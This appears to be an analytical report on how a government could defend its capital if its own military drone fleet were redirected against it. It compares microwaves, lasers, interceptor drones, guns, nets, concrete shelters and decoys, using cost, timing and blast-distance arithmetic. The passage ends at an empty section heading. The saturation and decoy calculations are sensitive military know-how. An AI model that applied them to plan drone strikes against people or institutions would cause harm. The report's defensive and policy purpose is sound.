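Directed energy has a large advantage over jamming because it doesn't depend on breaking a radio link. A drone that follows a stored route, or is controlled through a fiber-optic cable or by its own AI, still needs working wings, motors and circuits. Army Recognition's *US Army demonstrates Epirus Leonidas electromagnetic weapon to neutralize 49 drones simultaneously* makes this point about microwaves, and it applies equally to lasers. These weapons also avoid blocking recall commands, since a crew can leave the radio channels open until it decides to fire.

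The effectiveness of microwaves against a state's own drones is harder to judge, because a military can tell its suppliers to shield the electronics. Microwave power density falls with the square of distance, so shielding that let in 1 percent of the power would cut a weapon's range from 1 kilometer to 100 meters. The U.S. military would have a legitimate reason to ask for shielding, because China is also developing directed-energy weapons and American drones might have to fly against them.

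Shielding adds weight, however, and must leave openings for a drone's cameras, antennas and motors. A government that wants 200,000 cheap drones may not pay to shield every one, and those already in storage would be slow to modify. Public trials have not shown how much protection a typical military drone has. Loyal engineers could find out by testing Leonidas on the state's own drones, which they can do more easily than any foreign army, though whoever redirected the fleet might also have the results.

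Control of the weapons is a more serious problem. The military that owns the drones also owns these defenses, and it knows where each fixed weapon stands and where buildings or hills block its beam. A head of state could order the crews to hold fire or have the weapons moved before an attack. Software that limits where a beam may point helps protect pilots and bystanders, but local crews would need to be able to check and change those limits themselves.

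Mobile weapons would make the defense less predictable. The Marine Corps ordered a vehicle-mounted microwave weapon from Epirus in August 2026, according to Aviation Week's *USMC Orders New Epirus High-Power Microwave Counter-UAS System*. The weapon would still belong to a service whose own drones might be redirected, but if only another service's fleet were hostile, the Marines could bring it to the capital.

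### Whether cheap shots could change the balance

Supporters argue that directed energy could make shooting down a drone cheaper than building one. *Light speed weapons?* (2026), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says these weapons could bring a turning point in warfare because each shot costs very little and a steady power source gives them effectively unlimited shots. British officials put a shot from the DragonFire laser at about £10. Inside Unmanned Systems puts the American Coyote interceptor at $100,000 to $200,000 and a Shahed attack drone at $20,000 to $40,000.

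The low price of a laser shot is a strong argument for lasers in a long war, where a defender who spends more per drone than the attacker may eventually run out of money or missiles. The argument is weaker for an attack that might be over in a day, such as a coup, where the number of weapons already in the right place matters more than the price of a shot. If a $10 million laser stops nine drones in its only battle, the equipment costs about $1.1 million per drone, however cheap the electricity. If it stops 1,000 drones, the equipment costs $10,000 per drone.

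Microwaves have a better chance than lasers of changing the balance, because they could reduce the number of weapons needed as well as the cost. If the battalion's 300 drones flew at a parliament together, then by the earlier arithmetic the defenders would need 34 lasers within range. A few microwave weapons might stop them if the drones came in dense groups and had little shielding. Lasers could then shoot down stragglers or drones that approached one at a time. Israel is already combining methods, and in mid-2026 it tested Iron Beam together with Iron Dome's missiles (Greenberg, 2026, *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam*).

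Useful protection would require many more weapons, placed near the people and institutions at risk rather than only on bases. Washington, D.C., covers about 177 square kilometers, while a laser with a 2-kilometer range covers about 12.6. The city would need at least 15 lasers to put every street within range, and more in practice because their coverage areas would have to overlap and buildings would block the beams. Each weapon would also need backup power, its own sensors, a crew on duty day and night, an agreement with the FAA, and a way to fire without the national command network.

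High-power microwave weapons are expensive, but the Pentagon could afford them. An Army contract worth $43.6 million included two second-generation Leonidas systems, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Epirus’ Leonidas defeats 49-drone swarm with one electromagnetic burst*, so each probably cost no more than about $22 million. Ten would cost up to about $220 million, a small fraction of the Pentagon's request for autonomous warfare. But the Pentagon first wants a year of experience at five bases, so it will probably not have that many around American cities before 2028.

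## Interceptor drones and guns

Ukraine already uses interceptor drones by the thousand. Most are small electric aircraft flown by a pilot on the ground. They cost far less than any other active defense, so they are the only kind a country could plausibly buy in numbers similar to those of a large attack fleet. But an interceptor force is itself a fleet of drones, and someone could redirect it too.

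### How an interception works

An interception has five stages:

1. **Cue.** A radar or another sensor detects the drone and gives its position, height, speed and course.
2. **Launch.** The crew picks a meeting point ahead of the drone and sends up an interceptor.
3. **Approach.** The pilot flies toward that point using radar updates, because the drone is still too far away to show up on the interceptor's camera.
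4. **Terminal guidance.** Over the last few hundred meters the camera shows the drone, and the pilot or onboard software steers by the image.
5. **Impact.** The interceptor rams the drone or explodes next to it. If it misses, the pilot can turn and chase, provided the interceptor is faster than the drone and its battery lasts.

Suppose the crew launches from beside the target and the interceptor flies straight at the drone. They meet at a distance x from the target:

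x = v_i × (D − v_d × t) / (v_i + v_d)

D is the distance at which the radar detects the drone, t is the time the crew takes to launch, and v_i and v_d are the speeds of the interceptor and the drone.

Ukraine's RADA radars can track targets at 10 to 35 kilometers, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*. An ordinary Shahed flies at about 185 km/h. Russia's newer jet-powered drones fly at about 400 km/h, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026). The table assumes that the crew takes two minutes to launch an interceptor that flies at 250 km/h.

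| Radar detects the drone at | Interceptor meets a Shahed at | Interceptor meets a jet drone at |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 2.2 km from the target | Never, because the drone hits before launch |
| 20 km | 8 km | 2.6 km |
| 35 km | 16.6 km | 8.3 km |

Speed matters even more after a miss, because the interceptor then has to chase its target from behind. It is 65 km/h faster than a Shahed, so it takes 55 seconds to close a 1-kilometer gap, and the Shahed flies almost 3 kilometers in that time. It can never catch a jet drone this way, because the jet drone is faster.

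A chase is also easier to fly than a head-on approach. If the drone appears on camera at 500 meters, a pilot chasing a Shahed has 28 seconds to line up the interceptor. In a head-on approach to a jet drone, the two aircraft close at 650 km/h and the pilot has less than 3 seconds. Marc Lange, who tests interceptors, doubts that anyone can reliably steer a shoebox-sized aircraft head-on into a target of half a square meter. Chasing a jet drone instead requires an interceptor that can fly faster than 500 km/h, a speed Lange considers hard to sustain for more than a minute or two.

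The radar's height limits how early it can give warning, because the Earth's curve hides low aircraft. The greatest possible range, in kilometers, is roughly:

d = 4.1 × (√h_radar + √h_drone)

A radar on a 20-meter mast could detect a drone flying at 50 meters from up to 47 kilometers away. A radar aircraft at 6,000 meters could detect it from about 350 kilometers, which fits the 300 to 400 kilometers that UNITED24 Media gives for Ukraine's Swedish-supplied Saab 340. These distances are upper limits, since a small drone may reflect too little energy for a radar to detect it that far away.

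### What Ukraine has achieved

Ukraine expanded its interceptor force quickly in 2026. *A war of drones*, an analysis for the news site Texty (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), reports that interceptors flew nearly 55 percent more combat missions in March than in February and had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. The mission figure comes from Ukrainian sources, and the kill figure probably does too, so neither is an independent count. A single model, the P1-SUN, had reportedly destroyed more than 5,500 drones by July (Udinmwen, 2026, *Ukraine's latest interceptor drone is already chasing Russia's fastest Shahed drones*). The two kill totals may cover different periods and kinds of target.

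Official figures don't show what share of targets interceptor drones bring down. In *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counts 4,455 propeller-driven Shaheds, similar drones and decoys, plus 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds. It credits these interceptions jointly to fighter jets, missiles, gun crews, jammers and drone operators.

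*Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports a separate count of 408,000 for the year by late October, including more than 35,000 Shahed types. Soldiers record each hit on video in DELTA, the military's command system, and Brave1, a defense innovation body, checks it. This makes the total more credible than a bare claim, but it covers every kind of weapon and counts drones hit rather than interceptors launched, so it cannot show how many interceptors each kill takes.

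Results vary widely between crews. Of more than 300 air force interceptor crews, 170 had shot down no Shaheds in a year, and only 66 had shot down more than ten, the air force's deputy commander said in Delo.ua's *Понад половина перевірених екіпажів дронів-перехоплювачів не збили жодної цілі у 2026 році*. In one region, 24 of 28 crews had no kills. An air force spokesman explained that many crews were new and still learning. Deliveries of interceptors doubled in 2026, but crews also need training, sensors and reliable communications to use them well.

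Then Russia's drones got faster. Harasym and colleagues report that Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June and 1,500 in July, and that the share of all drones intercepted fell from June onward. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* that, in one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of the jets and neutralized 91 percent of the other drones. Speed is probably the main reason for the gap, though the 91 percent may include drones brought down by jammers. Altman (2026) reports in *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* that the Geran-4, one of the jet models, also uses altitude to evade cheap interceptors.

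Ukraine's commander-in-chief has since said that Ukraine shoots down 80 percent of Russia's jet-powered drones, but called the rest "a bloody awful situation for us" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Weapons other than interceptor drones may account for much of that success. Lange argued that no mass-produced interceptor could handle the jet-powered drones, and that Ukraine was relying on F-16 fighters and shoulder-fired missiles.

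New interceptor models are starting to shoot down jet drones. The STING S was moving toward mass production in September after its first kills against them (Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production*). The latest P1-SUN reaches about 354 km/h (220 mph), slower than a jet drone at 400 km/h, so its pilot has to approach from the front or side. Some twenty Ukrainian firms are working on interceptors that can catch jet drones, and two air force units are flying one firm's jet-powered model, the Griffen (Mukhina (2026), in *Twenty Ukrainian firms are racing to catch Russia's jet-powered Shaheds*).

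Production of the faster interceptors is still small. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said Ukraine was testing five types and would have about 400 of one model by the end of October, according to NV's *Ukraine to build about 400 units of new model* (2026). Ukraine shot down 2,688 jet drones that month. If each of those 400 interceptors had hit a jet drone, they would have accounted for about 15 percent of the total.

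### Cost per kill

An interceptor costs about $1,000 according to Livingstone (2026), in *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*, and $2,500 according to ZN.UA's *Українська мала ППО*. The faster models presumably cost more. At $2,500 each, the price of some other weapons would buy the following numbers of interceptors:

| Weapon | Price | Interceptors for the same money |
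|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 missile | $5 million | 2,000 |
| American Coyote interceptor | $100,000 | 40 |
| Shahed-136 | $20,000 | 8 |
| First-person-view attack drone | $500 | One-fifth of one |

The Coyote and Shahed prices are low-end estimates. UNITED24 Media, the source of the Patriot price, puts a Shahed at $100,000.

The cost per kill is the price of an interceptor divided by the share that hit. If one in three $2,500 interceptors hits, each kill costs $7,500. A defender facing $20,000 Shaheds spends less than the attacker as long as each kill takes fewer than eight interceptors. The savings over missiles are far larger, which explains the American interest. Livingstone reported that the United States and its allies asked Ukraine for help in March after using billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days. Reusable interceptors could reduce the cost further. TechRadar's *A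 Ukrainian aircraft is now hunting Russian kamikaze drones with jet power* describes one that flies back if it misses.

These savings would not apply to most of a redirected fleet, because a small attack drone can cost a fifth as much as the interceptor that stops it. A rich government could still afford the interceptors. Buying 200,000 of them at $2,500 each would cost $500 million, less than 1 percent of what the Pentagon requested for autonomous warfare in fiscal 2027. The radars, crews and training would probably be harder to provide than the interceptors themselves.

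### Guns as the last layer

Guns fire at drones that get past the interceptors. Ukraine's mobile fire groups, which mostly use machine guns on trucks, have to be close to a drone's path. They once had about a minute to react, but Katola reports that faster drones can cut this to as little as six seconds.

Larger guns can fire proximity-fused shells. Each shell carries a small radio sensor that sets it off near the drone, so the gunner doesn't need a direct hit. If a bullet has to pass within 30 centimeters of the drone's center, but fragments from a shell can disable it from 3 meters, the shell gives the gunner a target area 100 times as large. Automated turrets can also help with aiming. Companies that run their own air defense in Ukraine have destroyed more than 60 targets with them, according to the defense ministry.

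A gun crew can aim by eye without any network, but each gun protects only a small area, and rounds that miss may come down on the city.

### What a loyal crew would need

Most drones in a redirected American fleet would be easier to catch than a jet-powered Shahed. A small attack drone flying at 60 mph (about 97 km/h) is less than half as fast as a 250 km/h interceptor, so a pilot who missed could turn around and try again. Finding a small, low-flying drone in time would be harder than catching it.

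Hand-flown interceptors also avoid part of the identification problem. A pilot who sees a drone diving on a parliament can hit it regardless of the identification code it sends. An autonomous interceptor might fly past it if its software recognizes only foreign models. Loyal engineers could add the state's own drones to the software, but they would need to do so before an attack.

Interceptor drones would not be fully independent of the fleet they defend against. If interceptors and attack drones use the same autopilot software, a single faulty or malicious update could ground the interceptors while the attackers kept flying. If they use the same radio links, jamming the attackers would also cut the interceptors off from their pilots. Ukraine's variety of manufacturers reduces these risks, but twenty firms may still buy motors, cameras or flight computers from the same few suppliers. An air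 force that wanted independent interceptors would have to check who supplies the parts as well as who makes the drones.

Shared purchasing creates another dependency. Ukraine's defense ministry buys drones through a central agency, which contracted for 5.5 times as many in 2026 as in the same period of 2025 (Powers 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). Buying through one office, as the Pentagon also does, makes sense in wartime, when speed and volume matter most. But a leader who planned to use attack drones at home could send the interceptors abroad, or delay orders for batteries and spare parts, without giving any order that looked like preparation for a coup.

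Building enough interceptors is probably feasible. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range attack drones a day and plans to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). At 1,000 a day, a country would have 200,000 interceptors in less than seven months. But if the same factories made both the attack drones and the interceptors, their owners would have influence over the attack and the defense.

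### A city with 500 interceptors

Suppose a city has 500 interceptors, 50 crews and a radar that doesn't depend on the military's network. A battalion's 300 small attack drones fly together at the city's parliament at 60 mph. The radar detects them 6 miles away, which is the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the detection range for small drones, so the city has 6 minutes before they arrive. Because there is a standing no-fly zone, the crews can fire without asking permission.

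Each crew flies one interceptor at a time, launches the first after a minute and needs 30 seconds to prepare the next. The flights get shorter as the drones approach, and each crew has time for four flights. If half of the 200 flights end in a hit, the crews stop 100 drones. The other 200 drones reach the parliament while 300 interceptors are still on the ground.

Buying another 500 interceptors would therefore not save any lives. More crews would help, but even if they could fly all 500, they would stop only 250 drones at a 50 percent hit rate.

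Without radar, the crews notice the drones a mile away, when they have one minute left. If they launch within 30 seconds, each crew has time for one flight, and together they stop 25 drones. If they take a full minute to launch, as before, they stop none. The result would be much the same if the city relied on the military's radar picture and whoever controlled the network left the attacking drones out of it.

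Spotters with phones could recover some of the lost time. If they stood 3 miles outside the center and noticed the drones from a mile away, the city would have four minutes' warning.

| Source of warning | Time before arrival | Flights per crew | Drones stopped out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent radar | 6 min | 4 | 100 |
| Spotters outside the center | 4 min | 3 | 75 |
| Crews' own eyes and ears | 1 min | 1, with a fast launch | 25 |

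The figure for spotters is optimistic, because a phone call gives only a rough position and pilots would waste time searching. If only a quarter of the pilots' flights ended in a hit, they would stop about 38 drones. The figure for radar is also optimistic, because buildings would hide some of the drones and the attackers might destroy a lone radar first. The city would therefore need several radars.

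### When the interceptors are a fleet too

Any city that took the threat seriously would be tempted to let software fly the 300 idle interceptors. If the software launched all 500 interceptors after a minute and sent the later ones after drones that the first had missed, the city could stop up to 250 attackers with the same 50 crews. Automation would also help against jet drones, which leave a pilot too little time to steer.

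An interceptor fleet would also give the city 500 armed drones that fly without pilots. Whoever took control of them could attack police helicopters, shoot down the defenders' drones or, if the interceptors carried explosives, hurt people on the ground. Even keeping them grounded would help an attack by the main fleet. As with the attack drones, a plotter would need fewer willing pilots.

Designers can make the interceptors less dangerous to the public. An interceptor that rams or nets its target needs no warhead, although it could still hurt someone at 250 km/h. A minimum altitude set in the software would keep it away from crowds. However, an intruder or a disloyal supplier might be able to change that setting, so a hardware limit would be safer.

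A better compromise may be to automate the flight but leave the launch to people. Suppose each of the 50 crews has a rack of ten interceptors that cannot take off until someone at the rack turns a key. In a real attack, the crews could turn the keys within the minute they already need, so the city would keep most of the benefit of automation. A plotter who wanted all 500 interceptors would have to win over or fool 50 crews in different places, and each crew that refused would keep ten on the ground. The keys couldn't stop interceptors already in the air, so the crews would also need a way to bring those down that didn't depend on the same software.

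## Nets, shelters, dispersal and other passive protection

A city's interceptors need keys and other safeguards because someone could turn them on its residents, a risk that nets and other passive protection don't carry. Nets and walls already in place also work from the first minute of an attack, when the crews of other defenses may still be waiting for permission to fire.

### Nets and cages

A net stops a small drone mainly by tangling its propellers. Ukraine has hung nets over the streets of Izium, an eastern town, according to Michigan Public's *Ukraine strings nets over cities* (2026). Barriers along supply roads also spoil a pilot's aim, block a direct approach and make dropped grenades less effective, according to ArmyInform's *Trucks were simply burning on the road* (2026). A drone that explodes when it touches the net is still some distance from its target. A metal cage around a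 vehicle or a transformer works the same way.

How much distance the target needs depends on the warhead. By a standard engineering rule, two explosions produce about the same peak pressure wherever this value is the same:

Z = R / W^(1/3)

The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the explosive's weight. Suppose a net 3 meters from a wall keeps a small drone's 4-pound charge just far enough away to avoid damaging the wall. A Shahed's 100-pound warhead is 25 times as heavy, so it would have to explode almost 9 meters away to produce the same pressure on the wall. Fragments from either could still hit people behind the net.

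A Shahed would probably tear through a road net. A 200-kilogram Shahed flying at 115 miles per hour has about 264,000 joules of kinetic energy, more than 180 times the roughly 1,400 joules of a 4-kilogram drone at 60 miles per hour.

Ukraine has installed over 2,200 kilometers of anti-drone protection along its roads since April 2025, according to Finance.ua's *Україна облаштувала понад 2200 км антидронового захисту на дорогах*. Mukhina's *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard* (2026) reports that the government made such protection a national priority through 2028 in October 2026. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine to equip another 4,000 km of roads with anti-drone protection* (2026) set a target of 4,000 kilometers by the end of 2026, so the government is well behind its own schedule. The ministry announced an extra 1.6 billion hryvnias for the nets, which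 is roughly $9,000 per kilometer if spread over 4,000 kilometers, though other funds may have paid for part of the work.

Crews can build nets quickly. *More safe kilometres* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that Ukrainian crews put up 215 kilometers in July, or about 7 a day. At that rate, they could cover 20 kilometers of streets around a capital's main institutions in three days. They also had to restore 16.5 kilometers that month, because nets wear out and Russian forces deliberately damage them. None of these figures measure how many drones the nets have stopped. Soldiers in frontline cities still tell drivers to speed up under the nets, according to UNITED24 Media's *The last thing standing between civilians and Russian FPV drones*.

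American officials now recommend similar measures at home. Joint Interagency Task Force 401's *Physical Protection of Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a guide for local authorities, groups its advice under "harden," "obscure" and "perimeter." Hardening includes netting over entrances and power equipment, concrete walls, and closing a stadium's roof. To obscure a target, site managers might put a tent over backup generators, set up decoys, or keep crowds moving instead of letting them queue. For the perimeter, the guide recommends sending patrols beyond the fence to look for drone pilots, who may be one to three miles away.

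Perimeter patrols would do little against a redirected fleet, whose operators might be inside a guarded base. The rest of the advice still applies, and the task force points out that hiding a target requires no special legal authority. But it wrote the guide mainly with small drones in mind, and it claims only that modest obstacles can deter cheap consumer models.

### Concrete

Stopping larger drones takes concrete. Ukraine protects its power grid at three levels, and the head of the grid company described the first two in Ukrainian News' *Ukrenergo names 3 levels of protection of energy facilities from air strikes*. At the first level, sandbags and rock-filled wire baskets stop debris and the blast from a near miss. At the second, stronger structures protect against a direct hit by a Shahed. The third level is for missiles, according to Sheremet in *Government*.

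The concrete structures built to withstand Shaheds have a good record. Media Center Ukraine's *Second-level power grid protection in Ukraine shows 98% effectiveness* (2025) quotes Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs a Ukrainian energy research center, as saying that 74 sites had them by mid-October 2025 and had lost only one large transformer, to a direct hit by a heavy missile. The 98 percent in the title counts sites rather than attacks, so it would be just as high if Russia had never attacked most of the sites. Better evidence is that one site kept working after 13 strikes in a single attack. Ukraine's energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, says some structures have withstood up to 20 drone hits.

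Shmyhal also says that each structure costs less than one Patriot missile, which he prices at about $3 million, according to Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*. The $500 million that would buy 200,000 interceptors would instead buy more than 160 structures at $3 million each, and the structures, unlike interceptors, need no crews. Construction in the United States would probably cost more.

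Russia has responded by doubling the power of its drones' warheads and striking the same sites repeatedly, according to UNN's *Russia strikes the same targets with "Shaheds" up to 20 times*. By the blast formula, doubling the explosive increases the safe distance by only 26 percent, but this matters little when the drone explodes against the concrete itself. Ukraine planned to reinforce 100 key substations further.

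*Concrete Sky*, a Hudson Institute study by Walton and Shugart, reports that China has more than 3,000 aircraft shelters, while the US military has added only two hardened ones within 1,000 nautical miles of the Taiwan Strait since the early 2010s, excluding South Korea. Walton and Shugart call it foolish to leave B-21 bombers, which cost over $600 million each, without shelters that cost about $30 million. Even a shelter that protected only one bomber would pay for itself if it raised that bomber's chance of surviving a war by five percentage points.

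The war with Iran exposed the same shortage. A Washington Post analysis, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), found 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 US sites, though Iran used missiles as well as drones and some buildings may have been empty. An Iranian drone killed six Americans at an operations center in Kuwait that had little overhead protection. Iran also destroyed an E-3 radar plane that crews had repeatedly parked in the same unprotected place.

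### Operation Spiderweb

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on the Russian bombers that fire cruise missiles at it, shows most clearly what small drones can do to aircraft parked in the open. Reuters' *Satellite imagery shows Ukraine attack destroyed and damaged Russian bombers* (2025) reports that Ukraine's Security Service launched the 117 smuggled drones from containers near the air bases. The drones flew out through the roofs of parked trucks. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that the attack targeted five bases but failed at one because the munitions exploded on the way there.

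Estimates of the damage differ widely. The Ukrainian and NATO figures come from Meduza's *Ukraine's Spiderweb operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft and destroyed 10–30* (2025), and the American ones from Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). The last row is from *One year on, Ukraine's airfield blitz still echoes* by CEPA, a Washington think tank.

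| Who made the estimate | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian government | 41 | About half |
| Senior NATO official | About 40 | 10 to 30 |
| US officials | Up to 20 | About 10 |
| CEPA, a year later | At least 15 | At least 12 |

Even by the lower estimates, Ukraine destroyed one aircraft for every 10 to 12 drones it launched. Closed concrete shelters would probably have saved most of the bombers, because a small drone carries too little explosive to break through one. Russia has since built concrete shelters at some bases, including Khalino in the Kursk region, according to Euromaidan Press' *ISW*. It also moved most of its remaining bombers to the Far East, which lengthens each mission by up to 10,000 kilometers, according to The Insider's *Caught in the "Spiderweb"* (2025).

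Ukraine spent more than a year and a half preparing the attack, presumably much of it getting the drones close to the bases. Whoever controlled a redirected fleet could skip that step if its drones were already stored nearby. They might strike loyal units' aircraft first, before the pilots knew of any threat.

### Dispersal, concealment and decoys

Defenders can also make an attacker use more drones for each real target. If the attacker cannot tell real targets from fakes, the number of drones needed per real target is:

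n = k × (T + F) / T

Here k is the number of drones it takes to destroy one target, T is the number of real targets and F is the number of fakes. With 10 real generators, 30 convincing decoys and the 10 drones per target that Spiderweb suggests, an attacker would need 40 drones for each real generator instead of 10.

The same arithmetic applies to concealment. If attacking one building takes 10 drones, an attacker needs 80 to target a minister who might be in any of eight. A battalion with 300 drones could still cover 30 buildings, so concealment helps only if there are many possible hiding places. A fleet of thousands could cover hundreds of buildings.

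Ukraine dropped its Cold War designs in 2025 in favor of small, scattered and well-hidden positions, according to a brief from ICDS, an Estonian defense institute. The US Air Force also relies on dispersal. After its 2,000-pound bombs destroyed Iraq's aircraft shelters in the 1991 Gulf War, it concluded that shelters were a poor investment and planned instead to scatter small teams across remote airfields. The Cipher Brief argues that cheap drones can now find the scattered aircraft. Dispersal without concealment mostly gives an attacker more sites to strike, which is a real obstacle only if drones are scarce.

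### Why a redirected fleet makes passive protection more valuable

A net stops a small drone regardless of who owns it or what identification code it sends. Nobody has to declare the drone hostile first, and the net cannot be disabled remotely because it is not connected to a network. This could decide the outcome if a battalion's drones reached a parliament before the order to shoot them down arrived.

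Passive protection therefore does better than any weapon on two of the four conditions, since it doesn't have to identify its target and it's hard to take over. A head of state could still order soldiers to take down the nets or lock the shelters before an attack. That would take hours or days and people would notice, whereas an order for jammer crews to stand down might attract no attention. Electronic locks or remotely controlled ventilation would make a shelter less independent, because both could fail with the network. Manual doors and hand-cranked fans would avoid this cheaply.

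The military also knows its own shelters, and may have their drawings, their roof thicknesses and the list of who goes where in an emergency. This matters less for large fixed sites, because foreign enemies often have the same information. One analyst told The Washington Post that American planners had underestimated how much Iran already knew about fixed US bases. Inside knowledge does far more damage to decoys and secret locations. If whoever redirected the fleet knows which 10 generators are real, the 30 decoys add nothing, and destroying each real one again takes only 10 drones. The lawful government would need some hiding places that are not in the military's plans.

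Shelters are also limited by the size of the warhead they can withstand. Most of the 200,000 drones in the largest test case would be small, and a solid concrete roof should stop small warheads. But an uncrewed jet carrying 2,000-pound bombs could destroy shelters that had withstood hundreds of small drones, as American aircraft destroyed shelters in Iraq. A government could bury a few command posts deeply enough to survive such bombs, but not every ministry and substation.

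People also need time to reach a shelter. Someone walking at 1.5 meters per second covers 90 meters in a minute. A city the size of Washington, D.C., would need about 7,000 shelters to put one within everyone's reach on one minute's warning, which is all that crews relying on their own eyes and ears would have. It would need about 190 if an independent radar gave six minutes' warning. Many of these shelters could be solid basements.

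### Surviving a strike and living under drones

Most people can stay in a basement for an hour, and some for a week, but eventually they have to come out for food, medicine and wages, and someone has to repair the power lines. A fleet that keeps attacking can therefore control a town without breaking into any shelters.

Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine, is within range of Russian drones across the Dnipro River. About three-quarters of its residents have fled, leaving some 65,000. Officials say drones killed about 200 civilians and wounded 2,000 in a year (The Irish Times, *Human safari*, 2026). Hospitals, government offices and a theater have moved underground, and the city has dozens of miles of nets. At the netted entrance to the city, a traffic light shows drivers whether attack drones are in the sky (*Human safari, everything is flying here*, 2026).

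A UN commission concluded that Russia's drone attacks along more than 300 kilometers of territory were driving civilians from their homes, and called the attacks crimes against humanity (United Nations, *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks*, 2025).

Drones can close a road in the same way. In July 2025 Ukraine banned civilians from parts of a highway that runs 25 to 54 kilometers behind the front, and a regional official said Russian drones "fully control" it. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) calls this fire control, the ability to deny others a road without occupying it. This control also made it hard to deliver food and medical aid to nearby towns.

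A few hits a day can be enough to establish fire control over a road. On another highway, a soldier reported that Russia struck only two or three vehicles a day, yet troops began carrying supplies on foot. If 100 vehicles used a road each day and drones hit three of them, a driver who made the trip daily would have a 60 percent chance of being hit within a month, and most people would stop driving long before then.

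An attacker who uses one-way drones eventually runs out of them. Russia was sending more than 70 a day against Dobropillya, a Ukrainian supply hub. The table shows how long each of the three test fleets could keep sending 70 a day against each town if nobody replaced its losses.

| Redirected drones | Attacking one town | Attacking 100 towns |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4 days | 1 hour |
| 50,000 | 2 years | 1 week |
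| 200,000 | 8 years | 1 month |

These times are rough estimates. Drones that drop grenades can fly again, and factories might replace losses, but bad weather or a shortage of willing crews would slow the attacks. Still, a parliament with a week's food, water and generator fuel could plausibly outlast one battalion's drones, though not the national fleet. To stop the fleet's attacks, someone outside would have to recall the drones, shoot them down or take their bases.

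Kherson's government has kept working under drone attack for years, but the Ukrainian army defends the city and the rest of the country supplies it. A capital whose own military had turned on it might have neither advantage.

### What to protect first

To keep a government able to respond, protection should start with the people who can lawfully order the military to stop, and their deputies. They don't all need deep bunkers. Suppose a prepared basement has a 50 percent chance of surviving a day of attacks, and the government needs one surviving official with the authority to ground the fleet. Four such basements in different districts, each holding one of these officials, would raise the chance that at least one survives to about 94 percent. This assumes that the four survive or fail independently, so no single military file should list them all.

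If the head of state is the one who redirected the fleet, those officials might be the leaders of parliament, the senior judges and whoever is next in the line of succession. The government's usual emergency plans may then protect the wrong person.

The next priority is protecting the means of reaching soldiers and the public, because officials in an intact bunker can't ground the fleet without a working transmitter. A broadcast studio, a telephone exchange and a few radio masts should therefore get concrete protection before most ministries, along with the backup generators and transformers that power them. Spare antennas in storage would also help, since an antenna can't work inside a concrete box.

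Defenses still under the state's control should be protected next, especially independent radars, interceptor racks and crew quarters. They should not all be grouped together in the open, as Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb showed in 2025 when its drones hit bombers parked outside at Russian air bases.

This order puts officials ahead of the public. In a short attack aimed at crowds, the same money would probably save more lives in hospitals and apartment blocks. In a longer attack, the number of deaths depends mostly on how soon somebody stops the fleet, which favors protecting the people who can stop it. Governments can start protecting the public before they finish protecting officials. Nets over a hospital entrance cost little, and water pumps and hospital generators need protection early because people can't shelter for long without them.

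## What happens when the attackers number in the thousands

Nets and basements give a government time, but somebody eventually has to stop the drones, and every defense has a limit on how many it can stop at once. In *Countering Swarms* (2022), Bell, a US Army colonel, wrote that counter-drone equipment mainly targeted small numbers of drones that did not act together. Under the definition Bell used, 40 small drones could make a swarm. Four years later, Russia sent more than 1,400 drones at Ukraine in a day.

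### How many get through

Suppose the defenders take no more than one shot at each drone. The number that get through, L, is:

L = N − p × S

The number of drones that get through depends on how many attack, how many shots the defenders can take before the drones arrive, and the chance that each shot stops its drone. If 1,000 drones attack and the defenders have 600 single-shot interceptors with a kill chance of 0.7, the defenders stop about 420 drones and 580 get through.

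S is the number of shots that crews can take in time, which may be far lower than the number of interceptors they have. The city in the earlier example had 500 interceptors, but its 50 crews had time to fly only 200.

Once the defenders have fired all their interceptors, each additional drone gets through. The same 600 interceptors would let 180 drones through in a raid of 600 and 1,580 in a raid of 2,000. An attacker who doubles a raid from 1,000 drones to 2,000 therefore gets almost three times as many through.

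Defenders with interceptors to spare can take several shots at each drone. With k shots at each, the number that get through is:

L = N × (1 − p)^k

If crews fire two interceptors at each of the 1,000 drones, about 90 drones get through. Launching both at once takes 2,000 interceptors. If the crews have time to see whether the first interceptor hit, they need a second only for the 300 drones missed the first time, so 1,300 interceptors are enough.

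| Shots at each drone | Interceptors needed, all launched at once | Interceptors needed if crews check each result | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Up to 2 | 2,000 | 1,300 | 90 |
| Up to 3 | 3,000 | 1,390 | 27 |

Early warning can therefore save a lot of interceptors, especially against slow drones.

Operation Spiderweb destroyed roughly one aircraft for every ten drones launched. At that rate, even 90 drones would destroy nine parked bombers.

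### What the model leaves out

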